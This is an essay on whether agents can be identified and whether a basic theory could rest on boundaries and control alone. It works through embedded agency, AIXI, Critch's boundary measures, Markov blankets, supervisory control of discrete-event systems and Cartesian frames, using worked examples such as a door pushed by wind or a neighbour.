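# Can we know that something is an agent? Boundaries, control and theories that do without agents

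## The question and the argument behind it

An agent is a system that steers outcomes towards goals. Theories in economics, biology, ethics and computer science often refer to agents, and most of these theories take it as given which players, organisms or machines are the agents. How to identify them is a separate question. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as part of the problem of other minds, which asks how one person can know that another thinks or feels. People who work on the safety of AI systems have raised a newer version, and some of them have suggested that a basic theory need not identify agents at all.

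Someone holding a door half open feels it start to press against their hand. The wind may be pushing it, or a neighbour who wants to come in. The person can lean on the door and slow it down, but cannot stop the pressure on the far side. This is true in both cases, so it does not tell them whether an agent is pushing. A voice saying "excuse me" would convince nearly everyone that it was the neighbour. But the voice, like the pressure, comes from the other side of the door and is not produced by the person holding it, and a recording could produce it too.

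### Agents, environments and boundaries

The door is part of a boundary, which is the part of the world through which nearly all influence between an inside and an outside passes. Some writers call it a "membrane". A system's environment is everything on the other side of its boundary, so what counts as the environment depends on the system. The neighbour and the person holding the door are each part of the other's environment.

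The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023), defines boundaries as "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or an abstract space. Critch's examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. The separation is only approximate because some things still get across. Skin lets heat and some chemicals through, and people and goods normally cross national borders.

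Being an agent is different from having a mind. A thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature, and a company steers towards profit, and neither needs to feel anything to do so. Deserving moral concern is different from both. A patient under a general anaesthetic isn't steering anything but still deserves moral concern. People disagree about whether agency without consciousness could ever be enough for moral concern. In a discussion of *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1*, one reader argued that it could not, partly because an algorithm has goals only from the point of view of a conscious being who interprets it. Whether or not that reader is right about algorithms, the disagreement makes sense only if "Is it an agent?" and "Does it matter morally?" are separate questions. The door example raises the question of agency. The person holding the door might be sure that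 the neighbour is steering towards the hallway and still wonder whether the neighbour has any experiences.

### The usual model and its cut

Formal theories of rational choice usually assume a boundary between the agent and its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

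AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner, has the same structure. At each step *k* the agent sends out an action *a*, and the environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

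Here *q* is a program that might be the environment, *U* is the computer that runs it, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length. The innermost sum covers every program that would output exactly those observations and rewards in response to the actions, with more weight on shorter programs. The rest of the formula gives the action with the highest expected total reward through the final step *m*.

The agent appears in this formula only as whatever does the maximising. No program *q* contains it, since every *q* is computable and AIXI is not. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as consisting of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment, and call agents of this kind dualistic.

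Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sorts of parts as everything around her. People are in Emmy's position, and so is any real machine. The model's sharp division between agent and environment is therefore artificial as a description of anything real. An agent may even be unsure where to draw the line around itself. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, each might think that it controls only its own action, or that its decision settles what both will do.

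Still, the cut does some work, and theories that remove it run into trouble. Suppose that Emmy may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, then the probability *P(A)* of her taking the five is zero. To work out what the five would have brought her, standard probability theory has her compute

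$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

which has no value. Alexei never faces this, because his own choice is not among the facts he is reasoning about.

The problem gets worse when the program uses proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If this sentence were provable, a long enough search would find the proof and the program would take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the program would get 5 and logic counts any conditional with a false "if" part as true. The program can prove all of this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a sentence would be true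 if it were provable, one can prove the sentence. So the program finds the proof and takes the five.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since turned the common complaints about AIXI into formal statements and proved that the failures occur. They focus on a variant that models its actions and percepts together, as one history from a single universal probability distribution. All of this work keeps the concept of an agent. Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy as well as they already understand Alexei, and they assume from the start that Emmy is an agent.

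### The proposal to drop agents

A more radical response appeared in an online exchange under a post by Chris Lakin about what lies inside an agent's membrane. One commenter proposed that a basic description needs no agents, only membranes and environments "all the way down". The commenter argued that one can deal with an agent only through its membrane. An agent may also sit inside several nested membranes, as a citizen sits inside a country, and one has to know which of them one is dealing with. One therefore really deals with a particular membrane. The commenter applied the same reasoning to "you", since you live on one side of the membrane, in an environment that borders it, and a membrane of your own presents you to that environment.

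The commenter uses "environment" to include interfaces, commitments and ranges of possible events as well as regions of space. Several environments can overlap in one place. For example, an electrician and a dinner guest in the same house have different things to act on.

In reply, the writer welcomed the proposal and added an argument for it. The proposal needs "no privileged perspective", the writer argued, because we don't actually know that anything is an agent. We know only that there are membranes and things we cannot control. The writer likened this to solipsism, the view that one's own mind is all that exists, or all that one can know to exist or think about. The writer also liked that the proposal would make trying to control fate and trying to control another person the same mistake, since both are attempts to control something beyond a membrane. But membranes leak, break and grow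 stronger, and the writer worried that a theory without agents would need somewhere to record facts such as "stab this one and it will pop". The writer wondered whether that called for a further membrane, one level up.

The comment and the reply both recommend leaving agents out of the basic theory, but for different reasons. The comment appeals to economy, since the word "agent" adds nothing at the basic level if every interaction with an agent is an interaction with a membrane. The reply appeals to our ignorance about whether something is an agent. Neither reason depends on the other. Someone certain that a neighbour is behind the door could still prefer a theory that leaves the neighbour's agency out of its first principles, and someone who was unsure could still find that any useful theory has to start with agents.

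### Three meanings of "privileged perspective"

The phrase in the reply can mean at least three things, and rejecting one of them does not commit anybody to rejecting the others.

It can mean special access to one's own mind. The person holding the door seems to know that they intend to keep it open without inferring this from their arm movements. Describing "you" by a membrane captures how others encounter you, but leaves open whether you encounter yourself in the same way. The reply also needs a point of view, because "things you can't control" are things that someone can't control from one side of a boundary. Someone who holds this view can at most decline to rank one such vantage point above the rest.

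Privilege can also mean the agent's special place in a model, like the place AIXI occupies in its own formula. The membrane proposal is clearest as an argument against this kind of privilege, because it describes both sides of the door in the same way and marks neither as the one that acts. *Embedded Agency* also argues against this special place but keeps the agents, so giving it up does not by itself require an agent-free theory.

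It can also mean that one description of the world is the correct one. Proponents of membranes disagree about this. In the discussion of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), one participant insisted that boundaries divide a causal model, which is an abstraction from the physical world, and not physical space. Another came to doubt that the "piercing" of a membrane is an objective event, since it is not visible from every perspective. Critch makes a more ambitious claim in a passage that Lakin's compilation reproduces. He expects boundaries to "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences or utility functions do, which implies that some descriptions are better than others. Someone can remove agents from the foundations of a theory and still believe that there is one correct way to divide the world into insides and outsides.

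### The argument in four steps

Neither person in the exchange set out an argument, so what follows is a reconstruction of the reasoning that would lead from their remarks to a rule for building theories. We can call it the agent-free argument.

1. We meet other things only through interfaces, which show us what we can and cannot control.
2. Any such pattern could come from an agent or from something that is not an agent.
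3. A foundation should assume only what can be known.
4. So a foundation should not assume that other things are agents.

The conclusion concerns only the primitive terms of a theory, those it uses without defining them. It is compatible with the existence of agents, and it gives the person at the door no reason to doubt that the neighbour is one. "Agent" could still be defined later in the theory, much as "temperature" is in a physics that starts from moving particles.

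Step 1 depends on the word "can", although it looks like the safest of the four steps. Lakin divides an agent's boundary into unique abilities to observe certain things and to control certain things, and compares these to read and write permissions on a computer file. Observation fits into step 1 easily enough, because a shadow under the door is one more thing that the person cannot control. Control is harder, because "I can stop the door" is a claim about what would happen if I leaned on it, even when I don't. The five-and-ten problem shows how hard it is to make sense of such claims for a system that is part of the world it is reasoning about, and a theory of membranes inherits this difficulty from the theory of agents.

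*Behavioral mereology* (2019), an essay on parts and their interactions, provides a mathematical model for step 2. It starts from the everyday habit of treating things as black boxes, by which something that looks and quacks like a duck probably is one. Two systems count as the same when they produce the same observations under our measurements, whatever goes on inside them. If an agent and a mechanism match in this way, none of those measurements will distinguish them, but we can add others. For example, the person can say "wait a moment" and see whether the pushing stops, or open the door and look.

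The word "could" in step 2 is also ambiguous. On a weak reading, step 2 means that no pattern strictly rules out either source. That is easy to grant, since wind might by chance drop each time the person says "wait" and rise each time they say "go on". On a strong reading, no pattern even favours one source over the other. This is false, because nobody would expect weather to follow the person's words like that. The weak reading shows only that we are never certain, so on that reading the argument works only if "known" in step 3 means "known for certain".

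Few foundations could meet that standard, and membranes do not. The person at the door infers that there is a boundary, and an outside beyond it, from the same pressures and sounds that suggest a neighbour. If "known" means something weaker, such as "supported by good evidence", then boundaries count as known, but the neighbour may well count too. A defender of the agent-free argument therefore has to show that the evidence for boundaries and control is enough better than the evidence for agents to justify building a theory on boundaries and control and leaving agents out.

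The defender could instead drop the appeal to knowledge and rely on the commenter's argument. A theory that doesn't assume agency at the start covers both wind and neighbours, which is a reason to prefer it even if we know that neighbours are agents and wind isn't. But the theory is simpler only if it can define a boundary without presupposing agents. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) introduces a boundary as what separates the inside of a living system from its outside. A living system need not be an agent, but a definition that starts from living systems already restricts boundaries to a special class of things that excludes the wind.

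## Defining a boundary without mentioning agents

Critch's definition begins with living systems, but most of it uses statistical concepts that would apply equally well to a gust of wind. If those concepts can define a boundary on their own, they give the agent-free argument the neutral starting point it needs. The central concept is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about many uncertain facts at once.

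### Markov blankets

A grandmother's genes help to predict a child's genes. They add nothing for someone who already knows the genes of both parents, because the grandmother influenced the child only through one of them. Statisticians call the grandmother's genes and the child's conditionally independent, given the parents'. In general, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are conditionally independent given *x*₃ if

$$p(x_1, x_2 \mid x_3) = p(x_1 \mid x_3)\, p(x_2 \mid x_3).$$

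A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one variable, or a group of them (the inside), from everything else in a model (the outside). Once the blanket's values are known, learning more about the outside can't improve a prediction about the inside.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, gives the standard method for finding a Markov blanket. When the model is drawn as a network with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. In the door example, the neighbour might push because they have forgotten their keys, and either the neighbour or the wind could make the door press against the hand. The blanket of "the neighbour is pushing" would then contain the forgotten keys, the pressure and the wind.

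The neighbour's blanket includes the wind, even though the wind has nothing to do with the neighbour, because if someone feels the door press and learns that the air is still, the neighbour becomes a likelier explanation. A weather front out at sea is outside the blanket because it affects the door only through the wind. The same recipe gives the wind a blanket made up of the weather front, the pressure and the neighbour's pushing. Nobody needs to know which of the two is an agent to apply it.

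### Critch's four conditions

The network at the door describes a single moment, while a boundary has to last. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system by four conditions, which come to this in plainer words:

- It is a part of the world.
- One portion of it, the boundary, approximately separates another portion, the viscera, from the rest of the world, so that causes on either side have little direct effect on the other.
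- The boundary has active features, which carry influence outwards, and passive features, which carry influence inwards.
- The boundary and the viscera together carry out a decision-making process that keeps all four conditions true.

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states *W*₀, *W*₁, *W*₂, … in which each state depends only on the one before it. Each state contains every detail of the world at that moment, and Critch divides it into four parts: the viscera *V*, the active boundary *A*, the passive boundary *P* and the environment *E*. For a person, *V* might include the brain and the heart, *A* the muscles that move the hands, and *P* the retina and the nerve endings in the skin. The parts need not be regions of space, but together they must account for everything in *W* without counting anything twice.

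If the boundary were perfect, the next state of *V* and *A* would depend only on the present *V*, *A* and *P*, and the environment would have no way in except through *P*. Likewise, the next state of *P* and *E* would depend only on the present *A*, *P* and *E*. Real boundaries fall short of this, and Critch measures by how much:

$$\text{Infil}(\phi) := \text{Agg}_{t \geq 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

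$$\text{Exfil}(\phi) := \text{Agg}_{t \geq 0}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Here *I* is conditional mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much someone who already knows the variables after the vertical line can learn about one variable from another. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Agg combines the values for all the time steps into one, for example by taking their average or maximum.

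Infiltration is therefore how much information about the environment would improve a forecast of the system's next state if the forecaster already fully knew the system's present state. Exfiltration is the same measure in the opposite direction, and swapping *V* with *E* and *A* with *P* turns one formula into the other. When both are zero, the boundary is a Markov blanket with separate channels in and out. Critch calls the general case an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

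### A boundary made of bits

Suppose each of the four parts is a single bit. The outside bit is a new toss of a fair coin at every step, and the skin bit (the passive boundary) records the previous toss. The active bit repeats the inside bit from one step earlier. The inside bit copies the skin bit with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 it copies the outside bit directly, which is the leak.

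Say the skin bit is now 1. Half the time the outside bit is also 1, and then the next inside bit is certain to be 1. The other half of the time the outside bit is 0, and the next inside bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. A forecaster who can't see the outside bit therefore expects a 1 with probability 0.95. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

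so this forecaster faces *H*(0.05), or about 0.286 bits. A forecaster who does see the outside bit faces no uncertainty half the time and *H*(0.1), about 0.469 bits, the other half, for an average of about 0.234. The difference between the two forecasters is the infiltration:

$$H(0.05) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.1) \approx 0.05 \text{ bits per step.}$$

If the inside bit copied only the skin, the boundary would be sealed and infiltration would be 0. If it copied only the outside bit, the boundary would be fully open and infiltration would be 1 bit. Exfiltration is 0 in all three cases, because nothing outside depends on the inside bit. Even when the boundary is sealed, the result of every coin toss still reaches the inside, but later and through the skin.

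These bits could describe a cell, where the outside bit records whether sugar is nearby, the skin bit whether a receptor is occupied, and the inside bit whether a gene is active. They could also describe a flask of water, where they record whether the room, the glass and the water are warm. The figure is 0.05 either way. A defender of the agent-free argument should welcome this, since the measure treats wind and neighbours alike.

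However, the figure depends on more than the wall. If the outside bit never changed, a fully open boundary would also score 0, because a forecaster would learn nothing by looking outside. This is an example of the wider claim that what counts as a boundary depends on prior choices about how to describe the world.

### Rocks and decisions

Critch avoids the word "agent" on the grounds that living systems are often not very agentic. But the last of the four conditions requires the system to make decisions that keep it going, and a system that does this looks like an agent whose goal is survival.

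Whether it really is one depends on what "decision" means. In Critch's mathematics, a decision rule is any function that takes the present *V*, *A* and *P* and returns probabilities for the next *V* and *A*. Critch scores a rule by how well it predicts the system, and stresses that the score doesn't measure how well the system chooses. A perfect score is possible only if infiltration is zero. In this sense, a system perpetuates itself if a single rule keeps fitting it over a stretch of time, so its own behaviour must not destroy the boundary or make the rule false.

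A rock seems to pass this test. The rule "stay in one piece, warm up by day and cool down at night" may fit it for thousands of years, and nothing the rock does will make the rule false. On this reading, the condition about decisions doesn't presuppose agents, but it also fails to pick out living things. A stronger reading requires the system to bring about its own survival. That excludes the rock, but it puts something very like an agent into the definition of a living system.

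A theory of boundaries doesn't need the condition. The other three are enough to describe a rock's boundary, though they can't tell rocks from agents. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post that otherwise recommends blankets for thinking about agents, concedes that a rock's boundary is clear and usually outlasts a living creature's. The post suggests limiting how much information an agent exchanges with its surroundings, with a lower limit to rule out rocks and an upper limit to rule out pure noise. It expresses dissatisfaction with this test, which does look too weak. A wind chime takes in gusts and gives out sound at a moderate rate, so it would presumably meet both limits.

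A commenter on that post doubted that rocks are so robust. A hammer blow destroys a rock's boundary, whereas a person hit with a hammer will be injured but still exist, because people act to keep their internal states within a certain range. A hard enough blow would also kill the person, but the commenter has found a real difference, which is that people can repair themselves. The stronger reading of Critch's condition adds repair as a requirement, and a theory could do the same after defining boundaries for both rocks and people.

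### Things that move

A fixed set of variables cannot easily enclose something that moves. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents this objection, which came from the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Suppose that each variable in a model describes one small patch of a house at one moment. A cat in the hall will go to the kitchen if someone opens a tin, and upstairs if nobody does. If the blanket for a minute later encloses only patches in the kitchen, it will sometimes miss the cat. If it encloses patches in both places, it will always include a lot of empty floor.

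A Markov blanket is defined by the probabilities of variables before anyone learns their values, so waiting to see where the cat goes doesn't help. Someone who already knew every value could learn nothing about one variable from another, and any set of variables would count as a blanket.

The objection applies to things whose movements respond to what happens around them, which includes nearly everything people call an agent. It doesn't apply to a rock that stays put or a planet on a predictable path. A modeller could avoid the objection by using a variable for "the cat, wherever it is", but would then have already picked out the cat and wouldn't need a blanket to find it. This would be a problem for the agent-free argument, because one would have to identify the creature before drawing its boundary.

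John Wentworth replied that Eisenstat's notion of a blanket was too narrow because it required the blanket to be a set of nodes in the original network. He said that any variables will do if they make the inside and the outside independent, including variables calculated from the whole physical state, such as the temperature of the cat's skin. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post withdrawing the assumption that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model.

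Wentworth still thought that the simplest version of the idea left out some information about where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since one can know that skin temperature and similar variables form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both have a point, because knowing that a blanket exists doesn't locate it, but someone has to specify which function of the physical state counts as "skin temperature". One could search for such functions by looking for low infiltration, without using the concept of a cat, but the search would also find rocks and flasks.

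Demski also noticed a drawback, which is that variables gathered from all over a physical model need not have any tidy causal order. Critch needs the boundary to have causal properties, because otherwise it makes no sense to call some of its features inputs and others outputs. A commenter suggested a possible fix, which is to put a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, with every intervention in the physics corresponding to an intervention in the simpler model.

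Critch's own definition works better than a fixed set of patches, because Critch calculates the boundary from the complete state of the world, so the boundary can move as the state changes. But this isn't always enough. Biehl shows this in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern of cells that travels across the grid. Biehl describes a grid with two gliders, one of which has exactly the form and position that the other will have seventeen steps later.

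Suppose we have been following one glider. It may be the one at the back if we started just now, or the one in front if we started seventeen steps ago, before the one at the back arrived. The grid looks the same in both cases, so no function of the present state can identify our glider. A defender of Critch could let the function use the past as well, but that wouldn't resolve Biehl's other cases. Gliders can also appear, disappear and replicate, while Critch's division into *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* applies at every step whether or not anything is there.

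### Blankets in the model and in the world

Critch found after drafting his definition that it closely resembles one by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Friston's free energy principle describes living things as systems that keep their free energy low, where free energy is roughly how surprising their sensory states are. From about 2012, Friston and others used Markov blankets to mark the boundary between such a system and its environment.

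Bruineberg and colleagues think this work mistakes a statistical tool for a feature of the world. They call the original tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical border a "Friston blanket". A Pearl blanket belongs to a model, as a contour line belongs to a map. They argue that inferring a border in the world from a Pearl blanket requires further metaphysical premises, and that the conclusion then depends mostly on those premises.

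Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is Friston's simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles drift through a thick fluid and affect one another at short range. Friston recorded which particles influenced which others electrochemically, and treated the record as a network. He took the eight most densely connected nodes as the "internal" states and defined their blanket in the usual way, as their causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. In a picture of the soup, the blanket looks rather like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that, because the forces act only at short range, the particles that influence a dense cluster will naturally lie around it. They also ask why the network included electrochemical influences but left out the Newtonian forces in the same simulation.

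More generally, they argue that one can't use a blanket to find out what is inside, because somebody has to decide that before applying the recipe. In an ordinary network of twenty variables, the recipe returns one blanket if a certain node is labelled "internal" and a different one if its neighbour is.

Some writers in Friston's tradition treat any system with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent that gathers evidence for its own existence. If they were right, replacing agents with boundaries would change little, because every boundary would contain an agent. But this view seems to imply that rocks are agents, and the mathematics of conditional independence doesn't support it.

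Several philosophers defended blankets against the criticism. Some replied that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that a theory can rely on extra assumptions without being arbitrary. Others said the difference lies in the models, not in two kinds of blanket, so one can ask when the blanket in a given model matches a physical surface. The philosopher Andy Clark had already taken the similar position that a blanket in a model is a sign of some boundary in the world, though a system may have several boundaries and they may shift.

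This moderate view suits Critch's definition best, because Critch also starts with a proposed division of the world and measures how well it works. If someone drew a boundary down the middle of the neighbour's body, each half would constantly affect the other by routes that no plausible skin includes, so infiltration would be high. A boundary round the whole neighbour would do much better, and so might one round the neighbour's whole household. The measure rules out many divisions but can leave more than one, and we probably shouldn't expect more from it in an agent-free theory.

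### Boundaries that form, open and break

Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, argues that organisms differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their parts, including their boundaries. Nave concludes that organisms don't have stable Markov blankets, whether or not anything else does. Critch could reply that a boundary consists of features and not of particular molecules, so it can last while its material changes. That is fair, but the definition then has to identify the same pattern in changing material, as it had to with the glider moving across the grid.

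Living things also open their boundaries on purpose. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that let each other in to exchange DNA. One reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* objected to treating this as an unusual case, arguing that boundaries are a means of coordination and not the default. The reader compared them to cars, which are so useful that people might forget to get out of them. On this view, a baby acquires boundaries gradually, a dying person gradually loses them, and two people stuck in a tiny closet may be unable to keep any personal space. The reader preferred to ask which boundaries would be effective "given our situation and our goal".

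If that were the right question, it would undermine the agent-free argument, since only agents have goals and can coordinate on them. Agents would then come first, and they would make the boundaries. This is plausible for garden fences and national borders, which Critch also counts as boundaries, but much less so for cell membranes, which form without anyone agreeing on them. Another commenter replied that boundaries, as they understood the word, aren't things that people set. The two people in the closet have lost their personal space, but each still has skin as a boundary.

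A separate problem is what happens when a boundary fails, which prompted talk of a "meta-membrane" in the exchange under *What is inside an agent's membrane*. Critch's definition can handle part of this problem without a meta-membrane. A boundary leaks when infiltration or exfiltration is above zero, and it breaks when either rises suddenly.

However, the single number from Critch's formula can hide a break in the boundary. The boundary that leaks 0.05 bits at every step can be compared with one that leaks nothing for 99 steps and then lets in a full bit at the hundredth. Averaging the steps gives the second boundary a score of 0.01, so it looks tighter than the first, but taking the maximum gives it a score of 1, which is about twenty times worse. Critch allows either method, so anyone who cares about sudden failures has to use the maximum or check each step.

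"If you stab this membrane, it will pop" is harder to record, because it may be true of a membrane that nobody ever stabs. In Critch's model, such facts belong to the rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world. This doesn't require a second membrane, but it adds a rule for how the whole world changes. The person at the door has no direct access to that rule, and could learn about it only by the kind of inference that also suggests there is a neighbour. A theory that uses the rule assumes much more than "membranes and things you can't control".

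### Parts without probabilities

Some mathematicians have tried to define systems and their parts even more abstractly. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* describes a workshop where a small group went through the key terms of a talk and found that each of them understood the symbols differently. They had come to discuss boundaries but ended up negotiating what "system" meant. The post proposes taking interfaces as basic. A system is then whatever has a given interface, and an interaction is a way to join several systems into a larger one. These definitions don't mention agents, but the group still had to define other ideas, including "part of the system".

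Mereology is the study of parts and wholes. In *Behavioral mereology*, the mathematicians Brendan Fong, David Jaz Myers and David Spivak treat a system as nothing more than the set of behaviours it can show. They define a part as what remains when one observes only some aspect of those behaviours.

Suppose a bicycle's wheel turns three times for each turn of the pedals, or more when the rider coasts. If *p* is the pedal speed and *w* the wheel speed, the bicycle's possible behaviours are all the pairs with *w* ≥ 3*p*. The pedals are a part, because someone who watches only the pedals can't distinguish two behaviours with the same *p*. A pedal speed of one turn a second is compatible with a wheel speed of five, since the bicycle can do both at once. It also ensures that the wheel turns at least three times a second, since every possible behaviour has *w* ≥ 3*p*.

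The general definitions work in the same way. Let *P* and *Q* now be any two parts of a system, and let *s* range over the behaviours of the whole. If *q* is a behaviour of *Q*, and φ is now a condition on the behaviour of *P*, then

$$\Diamond\phi(q) := \exists s\,\big(s|_Q = q \,\wedge\, \phi(s|_P)\big), \qquad \Box\phi(q) := \forall s\,\big(s|_Q = q \Rightarrow \phi(s|_P)\big).$$

The diamond means that *q* is compatible with φ, that is, at least one behaviour of the whole system includes *q* and satisfies φ. The box means that *q* ensures φ, that is, every behaviour of the whole system that includes *q* also satisfies φ. These are versions of "possibly" and "necessarily" that turn a constraint on one part of a system into a constraint on another.

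This account makes no reference to agents. The 2019 essay on *Behavioral mereology* proposes adding life afterwards, by treating a self-maintaining thing as a part that ensures its own compatibility with its environment. Critch's definition instead includes self-perpetuation from the start.

The account is also very permissive about what counts as a part. "Whether the wheel is turning faster than four times a second" is as much a part of the bicycle as the wheel is. Because the theory has no probabilities, it also can't distinguish a wall that leaks once in a million years from one that leaks all day.

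One thing can ensure another without causing it. If sprinting ensures that a rabbit's heart beats fast, then a slow heartbeat ensures that the rabbit isn't sprinting, but the slow heartbeat doesn't prevent the sprint. When the person at the door says "I can stop this", they mean that their leaning would make the door stop, not just that the two always go together.

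## Controllable and uncontrollable events

Engineers and decision theorists have each defined exactly what claims such as "I can stop this" mean, and their definitions don't mention what kind of thing someone is trying to stop.

### Events that a supervisor can disable

In the 1980s the engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory, which deals with systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting or a message getting lost. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrate it with a machine that is idle, working or down. Once it starts, the machine either finishes and becomes idle again or breaks down and stays down until someone repairs it.

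A supervisor is a person or device that follows the sequence of events so far and decides which events to disable next. Ramadge and Wonham call an event controllable if the supervisor can disable it, and uncontrollable if not. Breakdowns and lost messages are uncontrollable.

Let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that the machine could produce, *K* the set of sequences we want to allow, and Σ*ᵤ* the set of uncontrollable events. The bar in *K̄* means that we also include every beginning of a sequence in *K*. A supervisor can allow every sequence in *K̄* and rule out all others only if

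$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

In words, if the events so far are acceptable and an uncontrollable event could come next, the sequence must still be acceptable after that event, because the supervisor can't stop it.

Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, gives the example of an office printer. The supervisor can stop the printer from starting but can't stop it from breaking down while it works. If we want a printer that never breaks down, the sequence "start" is acceptable but "start, breakdown" is not. The condition fails because a breakdown could follow "start". Ramadge and Wonham showed that every *K* has a largest part that satisfies the condition. Here that part contains only the empty sequence, so the supervisor can rule out breakdowns only by never letting the printer start.

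Cai also describes a warehouse robot that must obey traffic lights and stay out of an area where people work. One route into that area has no light on its last stretch, so the supervisor has to stop the robot one step earlier. If every stretch had a light, every movement would be controllable. The modeller therefore has to specify at the start which events are controllable, and this depends on the equipment.

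The modeller doesn't have to specify why uncontrollable events happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) write in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that they may happen by chance inside the system or by its "volition". Cai models the printer's user, like the printer, as a machine with two states that depend on whether there are printouts to collect. Ramadge and Wonham do the same with a cat and a mouse, which must never be in the same room of a maze. The supervisor can close every door but one. Both animals may move at first, but once one leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the other in. This works whether or not the cat is hunting the mouse, and Ramadge and Wonham note that the animals could also represent vehicles in an automated factory.

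The rules a supervisor can enforce also depend on the events it can detect. In another of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles use a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section. One of the crossings between sections has no detector. The supervisor has to make the same decision after any two sequences of events it cannot distinguish, so it must hold the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section.

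In this theory, a supervisor can prevent a "controllable" event but can't make it happen, just as a bolt can keep a door shut but can't open it. This is less than full control, which requires being able both to cause an event and to prevent it. Wonham and colleagues say they chose the word "supervisor" because a "controller" normally forces things to happen. Engineers can add forcing to the model when they need it.

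### The door as a matrix

Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, later developed a theory that defines these two abilities separately. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set *A* of options, a set *E* of environments, and a function that maps each option *a* and environment *e* to a possible world, written *a* · *e*. A frame can be drawn as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

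Suppose that the person inside can lock or unlock the door, and that something outside either pushes or doesn't. An unlocked door opens if something pushes it. There are four possible worlds:

| | push | no push |
|---|---|---|
| **lock** | *w*₁: locked, pushed, shut | *w*₂: locked, not pushed, shut |
| **unlock** | *w*₃: unlocked, pushed, open | *w*₄: unlocked, not pushed, shut |

An event is a set of worlds. "The door stays shut", for example, is the set containing *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₄. In slides that have the same title as the paper, Garrabrant (2020) defines what the row side of a frame *C* can ensure, prevent and control:

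$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\text{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

$$\text{Ctrl}(C) = \text{Ensure}(C) \cap \text{Prevent}(C)$$

Here *W* is the set of all possible worlds. The person can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent an event if some row lies entirely outside it. They control an event if they can do both.

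The person controls whether the door is locked, since the top row contains only locked worlds and the bottom row only unlocked ones. They can ensure that the door stays shut by locking it. But they can't ensure that it opens, because the bottom row includes *w*₄, where the door is unlocked and nothing pushes it. The push is uncontrollable, because each row contains one world with a push and one without.

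The four worlds make up fourteen events, excluding the one that always happens and the one that never does. The person controls two of them, "locked" and "unlocked". Four are uncontrollable, including the push. The person can either ensure or prevent each of the other eight, such as the door staying shut, but cannot do both. Step 1 of the agent-free argument relies on a contrast between what we can and cannot control, but even in this simple example, more events fall between those two extremes than at them.

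Garrabrant and colleagues allow the columns of the matrix to be either the choices of other agents, such as a neighbour, or the states of an environment, such as the wind. The definitions work the same way for both.

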